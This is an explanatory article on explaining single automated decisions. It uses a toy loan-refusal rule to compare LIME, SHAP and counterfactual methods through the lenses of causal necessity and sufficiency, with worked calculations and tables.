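# Explaining a single automated decision by necessity and sufficiency: how feature attributions and counterfactual explanations relate

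## One refused loan and two ways to explain it

Banks, hospitals and courts use trained models to make or support decisions about individual people, and many of these models are too complex for anyone to read off why a person got a particular answer. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that looks for the reason. Much of its work explains one decision at a time, after the model has been trained, by feeding the model altered versions of the input and recording how the output changes. This doesn't require looking inside the model, which would often help little anyway. Even the deliberately small network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), trained to predict law students' first-year grades, had 941 weights.

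The two main kinds of explanation in this work are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one model output. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that receives a different decision, and the features that differ explain the original decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) pairs these two kinds with two everyday questions. The answer to "Why was Alice refused?" is that her income is 20,000 dollars. The answer to "Why was she not accepted?" is that she would have been eligible with an income of 35,000 dollars.

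Researchers largely developed feature attributions and counterfactual explanations separately, and the two look unrelated because an attribution is a list of scores and a counterfactual describes a slightly different person. Since 2021, several groups have argued that both measure how necessary and how sufficient a person's features were for the decision. The argument is easiest to follow in a case small enough to work out by hand.

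### The applicant and the rule

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if income is low (I) and either there is a missed payment (M), or savings are small (S) and there is no guarantor (G). The formula for refusal is I AND (M OR (S AND G)). All four conditions are true of the applicant, so the model refuses her loan.

Four yes-or-no facts give sixteen possible kinds of applicant, and the model refuses five. Four of these have low income and a missed payment, whatever their savings and guarantor. The fifth has low income, no missed payments, small savings and no guarantor. No real lender's model is this simple, but a simple rule makes the right answer easy to see, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

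### Sharing out the refusal: LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the two most widely used attribution tools. LIME switches off random subsets of the case's features, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each altered case. It then fits a linear model with few terms to these outputs, giving more weight to altered cases closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the features' scores. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one text, the top-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

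They also state that the method's main limit is that there may be no faithful linear summary where the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. The loan rule shows this on a small scale, because it contains an AND, which a sum of four separate terms cannot reproduce. Fitting a linear model to all sixteen applicants with equal weights, a simplified version of what LIME does, gives coefficients of 0.625 for income, 0.375 for the missed payment, and 0.125 each for savings and guarantor, with an intercept of −0.3125. For the refused applicant, the linear model gives 0.9375, while the true value is 1. For someone with good income and the other three adverse facts, it gives 0.3125, while the true value is 0.

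The second tool is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payout. The rule adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. This credit depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

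There is an obstacle, which is that a model built for four inputs will not run on two. SHAP gets round it by drawing replacements. A feature that has "joined" keeps the applicant's value, every other feature takes values drawn from a reference distribution (the alternative inputs that stand in for "unknown"), and the output is the average over the draws. Write v(T) for that average when the features in set T keep the applicant's values and the rest take replacements. With F for the full set of features, the score of feature i is

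$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With four features, it equals 1/4 when T is empty, 1/12 when T has one or two features, and 1/4 when T has three.

For the loan, let each replaced fact be a coin toss between yes and no. If the bank knows nothing about the applicant, the refusal rate is 5/16, or 0.3125. If it knows everything, the rate is 1. The scores therefore have 0.6875 to share out. Here is the whole calculation for low income:

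| Other facts kept | Refusal rate, income replaced | Refusal rate, income kept low | Gain from income | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3125 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 1/4 |
| M | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| S | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1/12 |
| G | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1/12 |
| M, S | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| M, G | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| S, G | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| M, S, G | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 |

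Multiplying each gain by its weight and adding the results gives income a score of 0.432. The other three scores come from the same refusal rates. The missed payment adds 0.375 to the refusal rate if low income is the only fact already in place, 0.1875 if no facts are, and nothing if the other three are, because refusal is already certain. Its weighted average is 0.141. Small savings and the missing guarantor have the same score, 0.057, because the rule treats them alike. The four scores sum to 0.6875, up to rounding.

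That last property is called local accuracy, and LIME does not guarantee it. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning additive scores satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions. The first is that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its score does not fall. The proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, call the axioms' relevance to feature attribution debatable. Proving that the scores are unique does not show that they tell the applicant anything she wanted to know.

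Calculating Shapley values exactly is impractical for most real models, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates them with a regression much like LIME's. They show that replacing LIME's hand-picked weights with a particular formula makes the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. For four features, the formula gives weight 1/4 to each set of one or three kept features and 1/8 to each set of two, and it forces the fit to be exact for the empty and full sets.

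The choice of reference distribution can change the explanation. Lundberg and Lee define the replacement step with draws that depend on the features already kept, then simplify by assuming the features are independent. The two versions agree for coin tosses but differ in real data, where income and savings move together and independent draws can produce unrealistic applicants. SHAP users choose the reference by supplying a background dataset, which can be the whole training set for a small problem, or a summary of it or even a single reference case for a larger one. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Values*, shows how this choice affects the explanation of a single prediction. A model gives one male Adelie penguin a probability of 0.21 of being female, against an average of 0.51. Measured against all penguins in the data, bill length contributes most towards "female", while most features point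 to male. Measured against other Adelie penguins only, body weight is the reason for the low figure.

### Finding the nearest approval

The applicant cannot tell from the four scores what to do. Her missed payment has a score of 0.141, but with a clean payment record alone she would still be refused because of her small savings and missing guarantor. The textbook chapter warns that a Shapley value does not support statements like "if I earned €300 more, my credit score would go up by five points". *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) also opens with a refused loan. It points out that changing the most important feature may not be enough to flip the decision, and that this feature may be something the person cannot change, like race or gender.

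To find a counterfactual explanation, one chooses the desired decision and searches for the nearest input that produces it. With only four yes-or-no facts, trial and error is enough. The model approves the loan if only the income changes, but still refuses it if only the payment record, only the savings or only the guarantor changes. The shortest explanation is therefore "if your income had been higher, you would have got the loan". There are longer ones too, such as a clean payment record together with larger savings.

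For models with continuous inputs and thousands of weights, Wachter and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. With x for the original input, x′ for the candidate, f for the model, y′ for the output one wants and d for a distance, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises a candidate x′ for missing the wanted output, and the second penalises it for straying from the original. The method solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. This resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so the method starts it from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as further counterfactuals.

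The counterfactual then depends on how "close" is defined. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation). Using absolute rather than squared changes tends to leave most features alone, which makes the explanation shorter. In an example with a law-school network, they first used plain squared distance to search for the changes that would bring each student's predicted score to the average, keeping race to its two recorded values. For one student, the search lowered the earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, an impossible value, and barely changed the entrance exam score. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change that was large relative to that range added little to the distance. After they rescaled each feature by its spread, the same student's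 counterfactual lowered the grade average only to 3.5 and the exam score from 48 to 33.1.

One closest answer may still be useless to the person who receives it. The applicant may have no prospect of a higher income this year. Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) to return several alternatives at once, and to make them differ from one another. For k candidates c₁ to c_k, DiCE minimises

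$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first two terms serve the same purposes as in Wachter's objective, except that the penalty yloss drops to zero once a candidate is safely past the decision threshold, since the applicant needs an approval and gains nothing from raising its predicted probability to 99%. The third term, which is new, subtracts the determinant of K. This determinant is zero if two candidates are identical and grows as they move apart, so subtracting it favors varied candidates.

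Suppose DiCE is used to choose between two pairs of suggestions for the loan applicant. Pair one is "higher income" and "clean payment record plus larger savings". Pair two is "higher income" and "higher income plus clean payment record". All four suggestions lead to approval. DiCE measures distance between yes-or-no features by the share that differ, so each pair has one suggestion at distance 0.25 from the applicant and one at 0.5, and the first two terms are the same for both pairs. The suggestions in pair one differ from each other in three of the four facts, which gives a determinant of 0.67. Those in pair two differ in one, which gives 0.36. DiCE therefore scores pair one higher, and this is the right choice because an applicant who cannot raise their income cannot follow either suggestion in pair two.

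Neither method accounts for how features depend on each other in the world. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual in which a person gets a higher degree and becomes younger, and they propose using causal constraints to filter out such results afterwards. Wachter and colleagues note that if race is among the changed features, the decision for that person depended on race. They caution that the absence of race does not show the decision was independent of it, since a counterfactual describes only some of the things the decision depended on. The applicant who hears only about her income might wrongly conclude that the missed payment did not hurt her application.

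### The two properties behind both

A fact is necessary for a decision if the decision would have been different without it. It is sufficient if the decision would have been the same whatever the other facts were. Both notions also apply to sets of facts, and both allow degrees. Low income was necessary for this refusal, since the model would have approved the applicant without it, but it was not sufficient, since the model approves a person with low income, a clean payment record and decent savings. The missed payment was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself, but together with low income it was sufficient.

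The case for a unifying framework starts from the refusal rates in the SHAP calculation. If we keep the applicant's low income and replace everything else, the model refuses 62.5% of the time. If we also keep the missed payment, it always refuses. These rates measure how sufficient the kept facts are for refusal. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022) prove the general statement for yes-or-no decisions in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. It follows that a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of the facts already kept. Income's value of 0.432 is therefore an average gain in sufficiency, not a degree of necessity.

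Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, drawing on the philosophy of causation. They hold that attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP concentrate on sufficiency, that counterfactual methods concentrate on necessity, and that a good explanation needs both. Watson and colleagues instead describe a counterfactual as the smallest change that is sufficient for the opposite decision. For the applicant, the two descriptions amount to the same thing, because low income was necessary for the refusal and raising it is sufficient for an approval. Amgoud and Cooper, who study only counterfactuals, divide them into necessary reasons (which part of the case would have to go) and sufficient reasons (which new values would bring the change about), and put nearly all existing counterfactual tools in the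 second group. These terms have no settled meaning, which accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between these authors.

If both kinds of explanation concern necessity and sufficiency, we should, if anything, expect them to disagree, since a feature can do a great deal to secure an outcome without being needed for it. Researchers are still extending and applying the approach. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) moves from single features to whole regions of inputs, and *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability for prospect risking* (2026) uses necessity and sufficiency scores to check the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest in models that assess drilling prospects.

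Someone who can define the two properties exactly and compute them can answer questions about the refused loan that the four scores and the one-line counterfactual leave open:

- Which smallest sets of facts kept the refusal in place, and which smallest changes would have lifted it?
- If the bank can give the applicant only one set of facts, which should it be?
- How far can past lending records show what would have happened to her under other circumstances?
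- Does the feature at the top of a SHAP list pass a direct test of necessity, or of sufficiency?
- When LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual name different features for the same person, is one of them wrong, and what should the bank tell her?

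## Deciding what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

By the everyday definition, the missed payment was not necessary for the refusal, because the model would also have refused the applicant with a clean payment record. By two definitions in the research literature, it was necessary to a degree of 0.75 or 0.8. All three results are arithmetically correct, but they use different definitions of necessity, so a bank that reports one of them has to say which definition it used.

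### The but-for test

Lawyers know the everyday definition as the but-for test. A fact is a but-for cause of an outcome if changing that fact alone, with everything else kept, changes the outcome. Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), follows the idea back to Hume and Mill and gives it a formal version. (Pearl is the computer scientist whose mathematics of cause and effect much of this work borrows.) Take a model f, an outcome y, and an input whose feature j has the value a while its other features have the values b. The test has two parts:

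$$f(x_j=a,\;x_{-j}=b)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_j=a',\;x_{-j}=b)\neq y$$

In Pearl's version, every alternative value a′ must change the outcome. Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2021), who try to unify attributions and counterfactuals, require only that at least one does. The two versions agree on the loan because each fact is yes-or-no and so has only one alternative value. Low income scores 1, and the missed payment, small savings and missing guarantor score 0.

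The test needs only the model and the applicant, so nobody has to choose a population or estimate a probability. Courts rely on it too. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a follow-up also titled *Probabilities of causation*, note that a plaintiff must prove the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's action.

Its weakness is that it misses causes that have a backup. Pearl illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. A desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons his canteen, and the other, unaware of this, shoots a hole in it. The traveller dies. Without the poison he would have died of thirst, and without the shot he would have died of poison, so neither act passes the test. Similarly, given the loan applicant's low income, the missed payment was enough for a refusal, and so were her small savings combined with the missing guarantor. Changing any one of these three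 facts would still have left her refused, so all three score 0.

### Pearl's three probabilities

The but-for test gives a yes or a no about one case. Pearl generalises it to a probability over many cases, and adds a matching probability for sufficiency. Let x and y mean that the possible cause and the outcome are present, and x′ and y′ that they are absent. A subscript marks something one imagines doing: y′ with subscript x′ means that the outcome would be absent if one removed the cause. Then

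$$PN=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad PS=P(y_x\mid x',y'),\qquad PNS=P(y_x,\;y'_{x'})$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance, among cases that have both the cause and the outcome, that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance, among cases that have neither, that adding the cause would produce the outcome. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that a case would have the outcome if the cause were set to present and would not have it if the cause were set to absent.

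With the loan rule these are matters of counting, provided all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common. Four of them have a missed payment and a refusal. Cleaning up the payment record would get three of the four approved, so PN is 0.75. Seven have a clean record and an approval. Giving each a missed payment would get three refused, so PS is 3/7, or 0.43. And for six of the sixteen the payment record decides the matter, so PNS is 0.375. Tian and Pearl prove an identity that serves as a check:

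$$PNS=P(x,y)\,PN+P(x',y')\,PS=\tfrac{4}{16}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{7}{16}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7}=\tfrac{6}{16}$$

Pearl argues for keeping necessity and sufficiency separate because either one alone gives bad explanations. If someone strikes a match and a house burns down, the fire needed both the match and the oxygen in the room. Both therefore have a PN of 1, but only the match sounds like an explanation. PS distinguishes them, because the match's PS is the chance that oxygen is present, which is nearly 1, while the oxygen's PS is the chance that somebody strikes a match, which is much lower. Sufficiency alone also fails. A shot from 1,000 meters rarely hits anyone, so its PS is tiny, but if it does kill someone, we still want to say that the shooter caused the death.

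PS also differs from the rate at which the outcome follows the cause. Pearl imagines a lone rifleman who hits 99% of the time and a prisoner who has a small chance of dying from fear. When the rifleman fires, slightly more than 99% of prisoners die, because a few of those he misses die of fear. PS stays at 99% however common fatal fear is, because independent alternative causes do not affect it. Similarly, PN stays the same if something unrelated sometimes blocks the outcome.

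Past records usually give only upper and lower bounds on these probabilities. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still addresses this problem using Pearl's three definitions. The figures here are exact because the loan rule is fully known.

### Halpern's actual causes, and the pair alpha and beta

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has a different remedy for backup causes. In the form that Mothilal and colleagues use, a set of feature values is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

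1. The feature values and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some way to reset some of the other features so that keeping these values gives the outcome and changing them does not.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause is the special case in which condition 2 holds without resetting anything.

The missed payment now qualifies as an actual cause, because it would have decided the applicant's case if she had had large savings. Her small savings and missing guarantor also qualify, if one imagines a clean payment record. All four facts are actual causes of the refusal, and so is any feature value that would decide the outcome for some applicant. The definition counts both of the traveller's enemies as causes, but it doesn't help much with ranking.

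Mothilal and colleagues therefore measure degrees. Following Halpern's notion of a partial explanation, they define a pair of scores over a set of contexts, which are the possible circumstances of a case:

$$\alpha=\Pr(x_j\text{ is a cause of }y^*\mid x_j=a,\;y=y^*),\qquad \beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a)$$

The arrow means that one sets the feature to the value a, whatever it was before. Alpha measures necessity and beta measures sufficiency. If "cause" means "actual cause", alpha comes out as 1 for all four loan facts, because the freedom to reset other features makes the starting case irrelevant. So for counterfactual explanations Mothilal and colleagues narrow the meaning to but-for causes. With f(a, b) for the model's output when feature j has the value a and the other features have the values b, their measure is

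$$\alpha_{CF}=\Pr\bigl(f(a',b)\neq y^*\;\big|\;f(a,b)=y^*\bigr)$$

The formula and the accompanying prose differ, so it is a little unclear what varies. The formula fixes the other features at b, so only the replacement value a′ can vary, and for a yes-or-no fact this is just the but-for test. The prose describes the share of contexts in which the feature is a but-for cause. If the contexts are all refused applicants who share the fact, that share is Pearl's probability of necessity (PN).

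The fixed-b reading becomes more informative with continuous features. Mothilal and colleagues give a model that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with both features between 0 and 1, and explain its output at x₁ = x₂ = 1. If we draw replacement values uniformly from that range, changing x₁ alone flips the output whenever the new value is below 0.89, so x₁ has an alpha of 0.89. Changing x₂ alone flips it whenever the new value is below 0.5, so x₂ has an alpha of 0.5. Keeping x₁ and redrawing x₂ preserves the output half the time, which gives x₁ a beta of 0.5. Keeping x₂ and redrawing x₁ preserves it only 11% of the time, which gives x₂ a beta of 0.11. So x₂ is fairly necessary but barely sufficient, and no single importance score can represent both.

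For the loan, the betas are the refusal rates from the SHAP calculation when only one fact is kept: 0.625 for low income, 0.5 for the missed payment, and 0.375 each for savings and guarantor. The missed payment's beta is higher than its PS of 0.43. The model refuses four of the eight kinds of applicant with a missed payment, but one of those four has low income, small savings and no guarantor, and would be refused even without the missed payment. Beta includes that refusal, but PS leaves it out because it starts from people who were approved.

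Mothilal and colleagues argue that LIME reflects beta, since its regression estimates the beta of the actual value minus the beta of the opposite value. For the loan, these differences are 0.625, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, the same as the coefficients of the simplified LIME fit earlier. They also equal Pearl's PNS. This match depends on the four facts being independent and on no adverse fact ever helping an applicant, so it doesn't hold in general. Still, the match casts doubt on the claim that LIME is only about sufficiency.

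Mothilal and colleagues also define an ideal explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the outcome and contains an actual cause whenever the values and the outcome occur together. Low income and the missed payment together meet this standard. The researchers expect such explanations to be rare in realistic models, so they need degrees of necessity and sufficiency.

### The converse reading

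Watson and colleagues think that the field took a wrong turn with Pearl's version of necessity. They start from logic. To say that x is necessary for y is to say "if y, then x", and logic allows one to rewrite this as "if not x, then not y". The two statements are equivalent as long as they hold without exception. Once one replaces "if … then" with a probability, they come apart, because the share of y-cases that have x can differ from the share of non-x cases that lack y. Watson and colleagues choose the first form. For a factor c (any yes-or-no property of a case z), they define

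$$\text{sufficiency}=P(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1),\qquad \text{necessity}=P(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y)$$

The second quantity is converse necessity. If the factor were used to predict the outcome, its sufficiency would be the precision and its converse necessity the recall. A high converse necessity means that few cases with the outcome lack the factor. In the loan example, all five kinds of refused applicant have low income, four have a missed payment, three have small savings and three lack a guarantor, so the converse necessities are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6.

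They also prove that Pearl's PN fits into their framework as a sufficiency. Among people who have both the cause and the outcome, PN is the probability that the outcome would disappear if the cause were removed. In their terms, this is the sufficiency of the cause's absence for the opposite outcome. The proof is sound, but Pearl could accept it without changing his mind. Most people use "necessary" to mean "it would not have happened without this," and describing that as a sufficiency of absence doesn't make it a worse definition.

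The main example in Watson and colleagues' paper is a table of 100 loan applicants, half of them with a bachelor's degree. The bank approves 5 of the 50 graduates and 10 of the 50 others. Only a third of the 15 successful applicants have a degree, so the degree looks largely unnecessary. The inverse measure, the share of non-graduates who are rejected, is 40 out of 50, or 0.8, which would make the degree look important. Watson and colleagues conclude that the inverse measure overstates the degree's necessity by a factor of 2.4.

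This is a good argument against the inverse measure. It is less clearly an argument against Pearl's PN, because 0.8 is not the PN for this table. PN is the chance that the five approved graduates would have failed without their degrees, which the table doesn't show. Even with randomly assigned degrees, Pearl's bounds would allow any value from 0 to 1. The two measures also differ in the loan example, where the inverse measure for the missed payment is 7/8 (0.875) and PN is 0.75.

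Converse necessity has its own problem, because a feature the model ignores can still score well above zero. Suppose the bank also records whether the applicant's phone number ends in an even digit, and the model ignores this. Half of all refused applicants have an even digit, so its converse necessity is 0.5, which makes the 0.6 for small savings less impressive.

### The scores side by side

The table adds the phone digit as a fifth fact. All probabilities assume that the facts are independent coin tosses.

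| Measure | Low income (I) | Missed payment (M) | Small savings (S) | No guarantor (G) | Even phone digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause, this applicant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pearl's probability of necessity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Converse necessity | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Pearl's probability of sufficiency | 0.625 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
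| Beta | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| Pearl's probability of both | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

Watson and colleagues' measure of sufficiency has no row because it equals beta when the facts are independent.

The missed payment's three necessity scores, 0, 0.75 and 0.8, are all below 1 because applicants can also be refused for having small savings and no guarantor. The but-for score is 0 because she has small savings and no guarantor, so she would be refused even with a clean record. PN is 0.75 because three of the four kinds of refused applicant with a missed payment would get the loan with a clean record, and only her kind would not. Converse necessity is 0.8 because four of the five kinds of refused applicant missed a payment. The fifth kind differs from her only in having a clean record.

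The right answer to the applicant's own question ("would a clean record have helped me?") is 0. A regulator who wants to know how often the bank turns people down because of one late payment would find 0.75 more useful. Someone who wants to know what share of refused applicants had paid late needs 0.8.

### What the formulas leave open

The table scores one fact at a time, but the measures behave differently for sets. Changing only the missed payment or only the savings leaves the applicant refused, while changing both gets her approved, so two facts that each have a but-for score of 0 score 1 as a pair. PN for the pair is also 1, higher than for either fact alone. Converse necessity is lower for the pair than for either fact if both are required, because only two of the five kinds of refused applicant have both, which gives 0.4. Watson and colleagues' formula for a set of factors counts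 cases with at least one of them, which gives the pair a score of 1. Anyone who reports a necessity score for a group of features therefore has to say whether it means "all of these" or "any of these".

Another choice is whether the score describes the applicant, a population, or a group in between. Pearl allows PN to be conditioned on extra evidence. If we know only that an applicant missed a payment and was refused, the missed payment's PN is 0.75. If we also know that there was no guarantor, it falls to 0.5, and if we know everything about the applicant, it is 0, which is the but-for score. Watson and colleagues make a similar point about a loan applicant they call Anne. She can compare herself with one very similar successful applicant, all successful applicants in her age and income range, or every successful applicant, and the explanation becomes more general at each step.

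Sufficiency is harder to define for one individual. PS concerns people who lack both the cause and the outcome, and the applicant has both. Pearl illustrates the problem with the rifleman. If the bullet is found in the dead prisoner's leg, he must have died of fear, and this shot was not sufficient to kill him. But adding "bullet in the leg" to the condition of PS describes a living prisoner who already has a bullet in his leg and is about to face another shot. Pearl instead conditions on the evidence that would have appeared if the shot had been fired. This gives sensible answers for the desert traveller. If his body shows signs of dehydration, the shot at the canteen was sufficient for his death and the poison was not. If it contains cyanide, the poison was sufficient and the shot was not. The method requires knowledge of the steps between cause and effect, which a bank doesn't have if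 it can only feed inputs to its model and read off decisions.

Then there is the difference between setting a feature and observing it. Pearl's example is a garden sprinkler. Seeing that it is on suggests a dry season, but turning it on tells you nothing about the season. The loan scores avoid this issue only because the coin tosses make the facts independent. Suppose instead that low income always leads to small savings, and that people with good incomes always have large savings. Half of the applicants have low income, and the other two facts are still coin tosses. There are three ways to fill in the missing facts when one keeps a single fact and measures the refusal rate:

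| How one draws the other facts | Keep low income | Keep small savings |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the kept fact | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| From people who have the kept fact | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| As they would be if one brought the kept fact about | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Watson and colleagues attribute most of the variety among Shapley value methods to this choice. Drawing independently keeps the score close to how the model handles its inputs, but it includes people with low incomes and large savings, who do not exist in this population. Drawing from people who have the kept fact gives small savings the same score as low income, only because the two go together. Only the method in the last row separates the effect of income, which passes partly through savings, from the effect of savings alone, but it requires knowing which feature causes which. Mothilal and colleagues assume that features are independent,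 and say that this assumption is inadequate when the goal is advice on how to change a decision.

Converse necessity is the most sensitive to such correlations. In the new population every refused applicant has small savings, so the converse necessity of small savings rises from 0.6 to 1. But if refused applicants were given larger savings and nothing else changed, the model would still approve only a third of them. Even a fact that the model ignores would score 1 if it always accompanied low income, so a high converse necessity shouldn't count as evidence that the model uses a feature. Watson and colleagues see no need to restrict the two words to causal uses, and reject a claim by Galhotra and colleagues that other uses are "incorrect and misleading". That seems fair as long as the reader knows which use is meant.

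Even when the facts are independent, one has to choose a reference distribution. With coin tosses, the beta of low income is 0.625. If the reference is a single ideal applicant with nothing against her, it is 0, because low income alone doesn't lead to a refusal. If the reference is someone just like the applicant but with a good income, it is 1. If nine in ten people have small savings and nine in ten have no guarantor, it is 0.905. In that last population, the missed payment's PN drops from 0.75 to 0.19, because most people have the backup route against them. Mothilal and colleagues observe that the choice of contexts effectively defines the attribution method. No choice is neutral, so every score except the but-for score is incomplete without its reference.

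### "Had it not been" and "had it been"

Amgoud and Cooper start by listing properties one might want in a tool that produces counterfactual explanations, then prove which tools can have them. Of their five types of explanation, two are necessary reasons ("if your income had not been low") and three are sufficient reasons ("if your income had been high").

Pearl's version of the but-for test requires every alternative value to change the outcome, while the version of Mothilal and colleagues requires only one to do so. The difference is hard to see with yes-or-no facts, since not having a low income is the same as having a good one. Suppose instead that income can be low, middle or high, and that the bank would refuse a low-income applicant at a middle income too. Then "if your income had been high, you would have got the loan" is true, but "if your income had not been low, you would have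 got the loan" is not reliably true. Low income therefore passes the test of Mothilal and colleagues but fails Pearl's.

The framework has nine properties, or axioms:

- Success: there is always at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: cases with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation contains only facts of the case.
- Coreness: it contains only facts that every case with that decision shares.
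- Sceptical validity: changing exactly the facts named changes the decision, whatever the new values are.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the case does not have.
- Strong validity: no case with the named values gets the original decision.
- Weak validity: putting the named values into this case changes its decision.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that, for each row below, a tool satisfies the axioms in the middle column if and only if everything it returns is of the type on the left.

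| Type of reason | Axioms that characterise it | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, non-triviality | No |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, sceptical validity | No |
| Global sufficient | Strong validity | Yes |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | Novelty, strong validity | No |
| Local sufficient, credulous | Novelty, weak validity | Yes |

Low income is a global necessary reason for the loan refusal, because nobody without it is refused. It is also a local necessary reason. So is the missed payment together with small savings, because changing both gets the applicant approved. These two kinds of reason correspond to the two rival ideas of necessity. A global necessary reason is a set of facts with a converse necessity of 1, and a local one is a but-for cause in Pearl's strict sense. Watson and colleagues' dispute with Pearl is about intermediate scores.

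A sceptical sufficient reason leads to the outcome in every case where it holds, while a credulous one need only do so in some. Amgoud and Cooper use a toy program that suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would suggest the mountains, so skiing is a credulous reason for that suggestion. It isn't a sceptical one, because on a mild day the program suggests the cinema even if the friend likes skiing. Nearly all existing counterfactual tools return credulous reasons. Another theorem shows that any such tool that always finds an answer works as if it ranked all possible changes and returned the top ones. Some tools favour changing fewer features, and others favour a smaller total distance.

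The impossibility theorem lists seven combinations of axioms that no tool can satisfy, and every one of them includes success. For instance, no tool can always give a non-empty answer, name only facts of the case, and guarantee that changing them will change the decision. In the example of the reader on a freezing day, the decision is still the cinema if the weather changes to mild, if the activity changes to climbing, or if both change, to a mild day with a skier. The tool therefore cannot name any facts whose change guarantees a different decision. A tool also cannot always give a non-empty answer, name only new values, and give everyone with the same decision the same explanation. Amgoud and Cooper prove that for each combination they don't rule out, some tool satisfies it.

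They favour necessary reasons where these exist, citing cognitive science research which found that people prefer short explanations. One necessary reason can stand for many possible changes. For a trip to the beach on a hot day, the heat is the only global necessary reason, while there are eight global sufficient ones. They did not test this preference on users, and a person who has to act on the explanation may prefer a concrete target to being told that anything else would do.

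Their stricter definition also bears on two earlier methods that look for the smallest sets of facts whose change would alter a decision. When features have more than two values, these methods guarantee only that some new values would alter the decision, without identifying them. Amgoud and Cooper consider such an answer useless to the person who receives it. The problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no facts, as in the loan example, because each can change in only one way.

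## Finding the smallest sets of facts that settle a decision

A list with one score per fact can't show which facts work together. The average refusal rate of 0.3125 plus the applicant's SHAP scores for low income, small savings and the missing guarantor comes to 0.86. With the scores for low income and the missed payment instead, the total is 0.89. But the model refuses everyone with either combination. Low income and small savings give 0.80, although the model refuses only 75% of people with those two facts. Given a low income, small savings hurt an applicant only if she has no guarantor, and neither fact matters if she has missed a payment. A Shapley value doesn't show these conditions because it averages over cases where a fact changes the decision and cases where it doesn't.

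Scores that hold one fact fixed at a time can miss a cause entirely. Suppose a model flags a tax return when exactly one of two boxes is ticked. If we keep one box of a flagged return as it is and set the other by a coin toss, the model flags the return half the time. The rate is the same when both boxes are set by coin tosses, so each box seems to contribute nothing, even though the two together determine the decision.

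The remedy is to score sets of facts and report the smallest ones that are sufficient enough.

### A search with a threshold

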